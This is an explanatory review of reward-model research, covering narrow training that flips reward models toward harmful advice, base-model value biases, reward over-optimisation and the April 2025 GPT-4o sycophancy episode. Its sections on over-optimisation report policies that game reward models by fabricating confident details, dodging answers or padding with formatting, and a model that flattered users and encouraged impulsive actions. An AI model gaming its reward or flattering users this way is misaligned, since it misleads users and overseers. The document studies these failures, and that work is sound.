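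A standard benchmark would barely have revealed the problem. The Llama-based model's score on RewardBench 2 fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after medical training and to 79.0 after financial training, both still above the unmodified Qwen-based model's 77.9. Even on the benchmark's safety questions, it lost only 11.0 and 6.6 points, respectively. The model therefore seems to have learned something closer to a preference for bad advice that sounds reasonable than to a general preference for harm.

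### Are reward models more vulnerable than language models?

Puri and Prakash also trained the language models underlying the two reward models on the same pairs. They either fine-tuned these models to write the harmful answers or used DPO on the full pairs. They counted a language model as preferring the harmful answer if it gave that answer a higher average log-probability per token.

| Base model | Training domain | Language model before | Fine-tuned on harmful answers | DPO | Reward model |
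|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 87.6% |
| Llama | Financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen | Medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen | Financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 95.7% |

The reward models' preferences changed far more than the DPO models' did, but the comparison isn't quite fair. Checking which answer a DPO model makes more likely ignores the starting policy, which DPO uses as its reference point. A model could shift towards the harmful answer on every pair and still assign a higher probability to the sound one. Scoring the DPO models by their implicit rewards would be a fairer comparison.

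The language models' own writing changed less than their preferences did. On the open-ended questions, 1.2% to 8% of answers were misaligned after ordinary fine-tuning, and none of the 800 answers were misaligned after DPO.

### How the preference reverses

Writing the score in terms of the angle $\alpha$ between the last token's hidden state, $h$, and the scoring layer's weights, $w$, makes the reversal visible:

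$$r = w \cdot h = \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert h \rVert \cos \alpha$$

The score is positive when the angle is below 90° and negative when it is above. In the Llama-based model, $h$ has a length of about 145 and $w$ about 1. Before the new training, the average sound answer was at 77.9° and the average harmful one at 92.8°, which gives scores of about 30 and −7.

| Llama-based model | Angle, sound answers | Angle, harmful answers | Sound score minus harmful score |
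|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 77.9° | 92.8° | 37.1 |
| Politeness control | 89.9° | 91.1° | 3.0 |
| Medical training | 90.0° | 89.0° | −2.6 |
| Financial training | 90.3° | 88.9° | −3.6 |

All three kinds of training made the hidden states of different answers more alike. The angle between the hidden states of a sound answer and a harmful answer to the same question fell from 27.6° to about 4°, even in the control. Only training on harmful labels also rotated the harmful answers closer to the reward direction than the sound ones. They ended up just 1.05° to 1.42° closer, but this reversed most of the rankings. The scoring layer and the lengths of the hidden states hardly changed.

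Harmless training can also do damage that doesn't show up in accuracy. The control still ranks 90.5% of the test pairs correctly, but the average gap between sound and harmful answers has shrunk from 37 points to 3.

Much of this compression may come from a reward-centring term that Puri and Prakash included in training. In its usual form, this term penalises the square of the two scores' sum, which pulls scores towards zero. If two sound answers each scored 30, the penalty would be 0.01 × 60², or 36, while the preference loss for equal scores is only 0.69. The control may therefore have been learning mainly to lower its scores early in training. Repeating the experiment without this term would show whether narrow fine-tuning causes the compression on its own.

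Most of the compression also happened before the preferences reversed. After 10 of the 63 training steps, about 70% of the original difference in angle had gone, but the Llama-based model still preferred the harmful answer in only 8.1% of pairs with medical training and 3.3% with financial training. This order alone doesn't show that compression makes the reversal possible, since a gap that shrinks gradually from 37 to below zero has to be small at some point. Puri and Prakash acknowledge this and suggest fine-tuning with a penalty that keeps the gap from shrinking. Compression isn't necessary in every kind of model, since DPO reversed most preferences in the Llama language model while moving the hidden states of sound and harmful answers further apart, from 19° to more than 50°.

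### Why one domain affects the others

The reward models already ranked every test pair correctly, so they could distinguish sound advice from harmful advice in all eight domains. They could not have learned which legal advice is dangerous from a thousand medical questions. If they represent the difference between sound and harmful advice similarly across domains, reversing its effect on the score in one domain will reverse it in the others.

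Research on language models supports this explanation. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* reports an experiment in which researchers removed selected weights from language models and found that generating many types of harmful content depended on the same small set of weights. Puri and Prakash also cite earlier work in which a language model could learn to misbehave in only one domain, but misbehaving generally achieved a lower loss for the same amount of change to the weights.

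In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which questions would get misaligned answers after narrow fine-tuning. A model's activations on those questions before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation. The model's existing representations therefore mattered, but so did the training data, because the same starting model became misaligned on different questions after training on different datasets.

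The way reward models compute scores may help narrow preferences spread. If explicit reward models generalise mainly through their hidden states, as *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* argues, then training one to prefer bad medical advice should also raise its scores for bad legal advice when the two have similar hidden states. Hidden states were less of an advantage on maths and code, possibly because recognising good code requires different features from recognising a helpful chat response, whereas the eight advice domains share the familiar distinction between good and bad advice.

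Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect in language models can be brittle. A few well-behaved examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this was largely due to a difference in response length. When lengths were matched, the models could switch back and forth between aligned and misaligned. Length probably doesn't explain Puri and Prakash's reward model results, because the harmful answers were only 6% to 9% shorter than the sound ones in training and 3% shorter in the test. However, they ran almost every configuration only once, on two models from the same developer.

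Their results also can't show whether the distinction between sound and harmful advice came from pretraining or from the 26 million preference pairs. To isolate the base model's contribution, researchers have to train different base models on the same preference data.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. They used exhaustive token search, a method that Christian, Kirk and colleagues introduced in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025). The reward model scores every token in its vocabulary as an answer to a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This requires about 128,000 evaluations for a model built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Google's Gemma 2. Sorting the scores identifies the highest- and lowest-scoring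 single-token answers with certainty, including ones a test designer might not think to try.

The 2025 study compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "love", and the one built on Llama to variants of "freedom". Most of the ten models in the study also gave common words higher scores, which fits the preference for internet-like text in the GENIES tests.

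The 2026 study tested ten leading reward models on 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It classified the answers with a dictionary that psychologists built around two basic human concerns, agency and communion. Agency covers individual goals, with words such as "success" and "ability", and communion covers relationships, with words such as "family" and "friendship".

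For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, as expected if the models are responding to meaning and not just favouring certain words. The difference was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Even for the Llama-based models, the ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with five and none for the Gemma-based models.

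A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less consistent results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, whether the question was about the best thing or the worst. This looks more like a bias towards certain words than a difference in values.

### Tracing the difference to the base models

If the bias comes from the base models, it should be present before any reward training. Christian and colleagues checked how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to give each word as an answer. Both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions with only pretraining showed the same split between agency and communion.

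They also treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, much as DPO does. The formula asks what reward would turn Gemma into Llama. A plain ratio of probabilities gives too much importance to junk tokens that neither model would ever write, so they weighted it by the average probability:

$$\text{score} = \frac{p + q}{2}\,(\log q - \log p)$$

Here $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ is its probability under Llama. A word whose probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 scores −0.48, while a junk token whose probability rises a thousandfold, from one in a billion to one in a million, scores only about 0.000003. To check the measure, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "duty" and "obedience", and the measure recovered all ten.

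When Llama 3.2 3B was paired with Gemma 2 2B, the highest-scoring token was "Freedom" and the lowest, apart from a formatting symbol, was "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so larger base models don't seem to solve the problem.

### How much preference data it takes

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings. When trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the two models became more alike at first. The Llama-based model raised its scores for words like "families", and the Gemma-based model raised its scores for words like "choice". But the rankings settled about a third of the way through training, and a gap remained.

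They repeated the experiment with between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. More data reduced the gap, and it took roughly 100,000 pairs to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma. The choice of dataset mattered much less. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the Llama-based model persisted even with the most data.

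Yang and colleagues' GRM models still differed strikingly by base model after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. GRM preserves the base model's ability to write, which may also preserve its values. ANCHOR penalises drift from the pretrained model and could have the same side effect. Nobody has isolated this effect, and comparing the GRM models with Christian and colleagues' own models can't isolate it because their training data also differed.

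These experiments compare reward models with one another, not with people. They show that models trained on the same preferences can disagree, but not whether "love" or "freedom" is closer to what the raters would have said. One-word answers to very general questions are also unlike most preference data, so the labels do little to determine how a model scores them. On questions that the data covers well, the base model probably matters less.

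### What the labels leave open

Both studies suggest that preference labels often select among concepts that a model already has. In Puri and Prakash's experiment, labels on medical advice alone reversed a distinction that also applied to law and home safety. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, different base models trained on the same labels ended up with different values. Labels can also change a model's values, as the narrowing gap between Llama and Gemma shows, but this took far more data than the reversal.

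When training selects the existing concept that the trainers meant, a few good labels can improve judgements in many domains. If the concept is too broad, the labels can have unwanted effects. In their 2025 study, Christian and colleagues compared reward models' rankings with votes on a website where users rank about 7,500 things, people and ideas. "Black people" came around 203rd in the human ranking and about 6,591st on average in the models' rankings. They suggest that training against harmful text may have taught the models to avoid mentions of the group altogether. The site's users aren't a representative sample and a bare phrase lacks context, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

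The choice of base model also affects accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models on the same preference data. Within each size group, the best base model scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench than the Llama 3 model that developers usually chose. Models from the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families did consistently well.

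What a base model learns after pretraining also matters. The table shows RewardBench scores for reward models built from successive versions of Llama-3.1-8B, including three stages of Tulu 3, an openly documented training process.

| Starting point for the reward model | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Fine-tuned on example answers | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
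| Then DPO | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Then reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |

The preference data was the same in every row, so the 20-point improvement in safety came from what the model had learned from example answers. The later stages made the model a slightly worse starting point, although they included training on preferences. Ahrabian and colleagues compared only a few such models and used a small preference dataset, so more data might reduce these differences, as it did the gap between Llama and Gemma.

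## What happens when a policy is trained against a reward model

In most of the tests so far, the reward model scored a fixed set of responses. But in reinforcement learning, the policy shifts towards responses that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. Because of these inflated scores, the policy kept producing such responses until training collapsed.

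The reward model also has the least training data on the kind of responses the policy is being trained to produce. The starting policy seldom writes outstanding responses, so raters compare few of them and the reward model has to extrapolate. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) cites earlier work that found reward models poorly calibrated for high-scoring responses for this reason. A reward model can have this problem and still do well on average on a fixed test. *CriticHack* (2026), which studies visual reward models for robots, reports that one model's weakness was in the cases that optimisation makes more common.

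### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring over-optimisation with human raters is expensive, because researchers have to estimate true quality again at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model, and treated its score as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them. Finally, they optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

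They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is the average, over the current policy's responses, of the log ratio in the penalty that Stiennon and colleagues used. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed. At a KL of 4, the current policy's responses are typically about 55 times ($e^4$) as likely as they were under the starting policy.

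Gao and colleagues optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. The KL then depends only on $n$. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's possible responses that a given response outscores. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, while the best of $n$ has the density $nu^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. Averaging the logarithm of this density over the chosen responses gives

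$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This treats the possible responses as a continuum, and otherwise it is an upper limit.

With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the true reward set to zero at the start, the following curves fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data for up to 1,000 samples and then tested it on up to 60,000, so the curve was a prediction beyond 1,000 samples. The reinforcement learning curve is probably wrong close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

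As an illustration, take best-of-n sampling with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$. These are convenient values, not ones from the experiments.

| Samples ($n$) | KL | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The true reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$, which corresponds to a KL of 4, or about 148 samples. In the experiments, the proxy's score eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$. If it did so here, it would rise by 58% as the number of samples increased from 148 to 60,000, while the true reward fell by a third.

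### Why the true reward falls

Some disappointment is unavoidable whenever people select on a noisy measure. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus an independent error, both normally distributed. The share of any gain in score that is real is then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the true reward has three times the variance of the error, three quarters of the gain in proxy score is a gain in true reward. But this kind of error can't make the true reward fall, because a higher score still means a better response on average. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the proxy's training distribution, where a shortcut such as length may no longer correlate with quality.

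Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, which fits this explanation if they extrapolate better. More preference data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit formula for the effect of data. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL.

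Gao and colleagues found that the true reward at any given KL was about the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. KL also can't be used to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moves the policy much further in KL than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement.

Later work supports the general pattern but not a universal curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) treated GPT-4's verdicts as the true reward and found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Correcting for response length did not stop the over-optimisation. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) stresses that optimising an imperfect proxy need not make the true reward rise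 and then fall. If a proxy overrates every response by the same amount, selecting on its scores does no harm. The harm depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimisation finds.

### Invented facts and evasive answers

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, offer one of the most detailed recent measurements. They trained small Qwen and Llama policies against small Qwen and Llama reward models, in all four combinations. Their gold standard was the average of two Skywork reward models, the same two that Puri and Prakash used. They put all scores on a common scale and calculated the share of the proxy's gain that the gold score didn't match:

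$$\text{capture index} = 1 - \frac{\text{gain in gold score}}{\text{gain in proxy score}}$$

If the proxy's score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score rises by 1.2, the index is 0.4. In the table, the questions without an answer are ordinary factual ones, while those in the fabrication test are about things that don't exist, such as made-up laws and novels.

| Policy | Reward model | Capture index | Correct | No answer given | Fabricates |
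|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | – | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | – | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen and Llama reward models were trained on pairs from the same pool and were equally accurate on held-out pairs (79.8%), but policies trained against them behaved in opposite ways. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details, and its policies invented such details. The Llama model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and its policies explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it. The difference may not come from the base models alone, since Wang and colleagues had to train the Qwen model on fewer pairs to equalise the accuracies.

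The gold score levelled off and never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to their KL penalty, which Gao and colleagues had left out of most of their runs. But correct answers to factual questions became rarer in all four combinations, so training harmed the policy even though the gold score on the usual prompts stayed stable.

More preference data greatly reduced the average capture index. When Wang and colleagues picked the best of 64 responses, the index was 0.42 for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 0.25 for 20,000 and 0.17 for 80,000. Using a policy and a reward model from the same family mattered much less. Reward models scored their own family's responses about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but optimisation didn't widen this gap.

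These models have only 1 to 2 billion parameters. In three series of public models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that lists, headings and other formatting became more common during preference training, but not during later training on checkable problems. Formatting accounted for 35% of the unearned reward when the policy and reward model were both Qwen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that over-optimisation persists across training methods and model sizes, and that reward models that reason before judging often lose their advantage once a policy is trained against them.

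### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a response that fools one may not fool the rest. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways. They took the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

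$$R = \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_5) - \lambda\, \text{variance}(r_1, \dots, r_5)$$

The invented scores below show how these differ, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bad, fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 8 | 2.4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Bad, fools every model | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The mean still lets through the response that fools one model, while the other two rules reject it. No rule catches the last response.

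Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and, in some experiments, flipped 25% of its labels to imitate disagreement between raters. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. There was no over-optimisation with the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, these rules reduced over-optimisation but only eliminated it when the researchers added a KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the policy's performance.

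Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This produced 25 reward models of each size, which were almost equally accurate on pairs similar to their training data. But reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

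This makes differently pretrained models more useful in an ensemble. On summaries of Reddit posts, the response chosen by such an ensemble beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, versus 87.3% when the members shared their pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. Comparisons don't fix the level of the scores, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a reward-centring term like Puri and Prakash's. Without it, the lowest or median score in an ensemble would mean little.

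Even these ensembles failed when every member shared an error. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the policy's responses did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Policies trained for factual accuracy on news summaries wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which avoids mistakes by leaving information out. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

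Building an ensemble from different base models doesn't guarantee an improvement either. When Wang and colleagues trained a policy on the lower of the scores from two reward models of different families, AI judges preferred it to the starting policy 61.4% of the time, compared with 66.6% for a policy trained on a single reward model. The ensemble-trained policy's responses were long, averaging 728 tokens. The ensemble had only two members, but taking the lowest score is the kind of cautious rule that worked well for Coste and colleagues.

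Ensembles are also slow, because every member has to score every response. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, instead average the weights of several fine-tuned reward models to make one:

$$\phi_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \phi_i$$

Here $\phi_i$ stands for all the weights of model $i$. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks normally produces nonsense. *WARM* relies on the observation that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model stay linearly connected, so blends of their weights still work. The aim is to handle distribution shift and inconsistent preferences better while running only one network. But because all the models must start from the same pretrained model, the method can't use differently pretrained members, which Eisenstein and colleagues found most helpful.

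Wolf and colleagues note that averaged models had outperformed ensembles in earlier work, but they found little difference between the two. Neither did much better than the newest reward model alone. Their test was harder, though, because they combined models trained on the responses of different policies.

### Collecting new labels as the policy changes

Another remedy is to repeat the whole process with fresh comparisons of the current policy's responses. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement learning curve. Suppose that a policy covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, that the coefficients stay the same, and that the distances add up. Each round then contributes $\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log \frac{d}{k}\right)$, and the total is

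$$R = d(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

The last term is the gain from relabelling. It grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. It also depends on $\beta$, so relabelling corrects the errors from unfamiliar responses but not those from ordinary selection on noise.

Wolf and colleagues tested this over four rounds, using a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of raters. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third round. Above a KL of about 200, the first round's policy fell below its starting quality, while the later rounds' policies stayed above it.

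Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, partly because it had more data. But using only the latest round's labels, which kept the amount of data constant, was also much better than stopping after one round. Wolf and colleagues also found it safest to restart from the original policy each round. Policies that continued from an over-optimised one often failed to recover, even with a better reward model, partly because their responses had become too uniform.

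Wang and colleagues used new judgements to correct individual rewards rather than to retrain the reward model. On a random sample of responses, they replaced the reward model's score with the gold score and subtracted a penalty if the reward model had overrated the response. They kept the expected penalty constant, so rarer checks carried larger penalties. Checking 20% of responses raised the policy's win rate to 71.4%, while checking 2% gave 67.2%, barely better than no checks. Rare, large penalties probably made training unstable because a few responses dominated each update.

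In this experiment, the checks required only computing time. A run involves about 307,000 responses, so human raters would have to judge more than 60,000 to check 20%. Both methods also assume that the new labels are correct, which may not be true for the hard-to-supervise research tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

### Rating several qualities at once

A single preference label doesn't show whether a response won because it was correct, clear or merely long. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, add ratings of separate attributes, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity. Their method, SMORM, gives one network two output layers. One produces the usual score, $r$, and the other a list of attribute scores, $a$, which should match the ratings, $a^*$:

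$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}}) + \lVert a - a^{*} \rVert^2$$

Both layers take the same hidden state as input, so training the model to predict the attributes also changes the representation used to compute the main score. The attribute ratings and preference labels can come from different responses, which helps because attribute ratings are scarcer.

Zhang and colleagues tested over-optimisation under a shift in prompts. They trained reward models on Skywork preferences and attribute ratings from HelpSteer2, but took the policy's prompts from Unified-Feedback. With Gemma-2B, GRM, which preserves the reward model's ability to generate text, raised the gold score in reinforcement learning but lowered it in best-of-n sampling. ODIN, which separates quality from length, did the opposite. SMORM raised the gold score in both. It did about as well with the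 main score alone as with both layers, so the attribute ratings seem to have helped mainly through the shared representation.

Training two separate reward models and averaging their scores did worse in best-of-n sampling than using an ordinary reward model, because the attribute model was weak. Joint training fixed much of that weakness, raising the attribute layer's RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9 with Mistral-7B and 40,000 preference pairs.

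Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a high main score guarantees a minimum average attribute score. But the model produces both scores, so the guarantee doesn't help when both are wrong. The tests were fairly mild. Best-of-n sampling stopped at 405 responses, and with Mistral-7B neither the ordinary reward model nor GRM showed clear over-optimisation under the same shift, though SMORM still did better. The gold model was trained on Unified-Feedback, so a higher gold score means closer agreement with that dataset's preferences, not necessarily with those of people in general.

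### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

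OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the response. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

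An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank response scores 2 on the main signal and 0 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 1 and 3. If the main signal has a weight of 0.9 and user feedback 0.1, the frank response wins by 1.8 to 1.2. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering one wins by the same margin, even though neither signal has become less accurate.

OpenAI's tests before the release mostly looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. Its user trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had added to training. If that feedback favours agreement, these trials will make a sycophantic model look better.

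The episode is good evidence that optimising for approval can go wrong in a widely used product, but weaker evidence about how reward models generalise. OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned button presses into a reward. It probably used a reward model, since a new response written during training has no button presses. That model may have predicted users' reactions correctly, in which case the fault would lie in treating those reactions as a measure of quality. Gao and colleagues' experiments leave out this problem because they define their gold model as correct.

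Wang and colleagues' results fit this reading. Their reward models gave similar scores whether or not a response adopted a user's wrong answer, and training didn't make the policies more sycophantic. They conjecture that training would have increased sycophancy if the reward models had favoured agreement. OpenAI says user feedback can favour agreement, but it called its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the new feedback signal from that of the other changes.

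## More preference data, and judges that write out their criteria

More data might fix many of the failures described so far, since a reward model trained on enough short winning answers is less likely to rely on length. Another approach replaces the reward model that outputs only a score with a language model that reasons about each response before grading it.

### Fifteen million forum votes

Paid comparisons are expensive, but internet forums already hold huge numbers of votes. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, a project of Alibaba's Qwen team, turned these votes into preference data. For each forum question, they randomly picked two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and labelled the one with more as chosen.

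They first trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. The model trained on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, scored highest on RewardBench, with 84.4 compared with 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. Training only on StackExchange's maths site gave 83.3. Training on votes for maths answers therefore gave the model much of what it needed to judge chat and safety. The GENIES tests also found strong transfer between distant subjects, although the GENIES probes showed that a model can transfer well even when it has learned the wrong rule.

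The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, using each pair once. They measured the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets of three kinds.

| Kind of test | Examples | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers | Inserted factual errors, fluent answers that miss the question | Loss fell steadily at every model size |
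| Objective questions | Maths, code, science | The smallest model improved on none, the middle one on a few, the largest on all |
| Subjective preference | Votes by chatbot users, expert ratings, GPT-4's choices | Loss soon levelled off or rose at every size |

On deceptive answers, the loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. Wang and colleagues conclude that reward models may fall for superficially good answers partly because they have too little training data. On objective questions, the data seems to help only if the model already knows enough about the subject. The 7-billion-parameter model got worse on hard science questions as training went on.

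### Why subjective preference did not improve

Wang and colleagues suspect that their models were learning preferences that conflict with those in the subjective tests, especially about style. Early in training, a model correctly ranked 82% of held-out pairs when the longer answer had won, but only 57% when the shorter one had. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose. In the PRISM and Community datasets, by contrast, small reward models handled such exceptions mainly by memorising them. The forum-trained models gradually relied less on length and formatting, which would lower their scores on any test whose raters like long, heavily formatted answers.

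To check this, the researchers combined the model's score difference with the difference in style between the two answers:

$$R = \alpha\,(r_A - r_B) + \beta \cdot z$$

Here $z$ lists the differences in length and in the numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. They fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the test labels, so that each model's predictions accounted for the raters' taste in style as fully as possible. This lowered the loss considerably on chatbot users' votes and on GPT-4's choices, and lowered it more for larger models and longer training. With style accounted for, the largest model beat the middle one on two of the three subjective tests.

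Style can't be the whole explanation, though. The correction made little difference to the expert ratings, where more training data brought no improvement with or without it. The researchers call this lack of improvement an open question.

Noise in the labels could also stop the loss from falling. If people split 60 to 40 on a pair, a model that gives the favourite a lead of 0.4 has an average loss of 0.67. If training increases the lead to 3, the loss rises to 1.25 although the ranking hasn't changed. But fitting $\alpha$ largely corrects for leads that are too large overall, and there was still no improvement. People who vote on StackExchange may simply want different things from people who chat with a language model.

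Forum votes were still a useful starting point. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary preference datasets, either directly or after the forum training. In the table, the number before each arrow is the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy when fine-tuned directly, and the number after it is the accuracy when the model was trained on forum votes first.

| Test | Fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs | Fine-tuned on 800,000 pairs |
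|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users' votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Maths (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Deceptive answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

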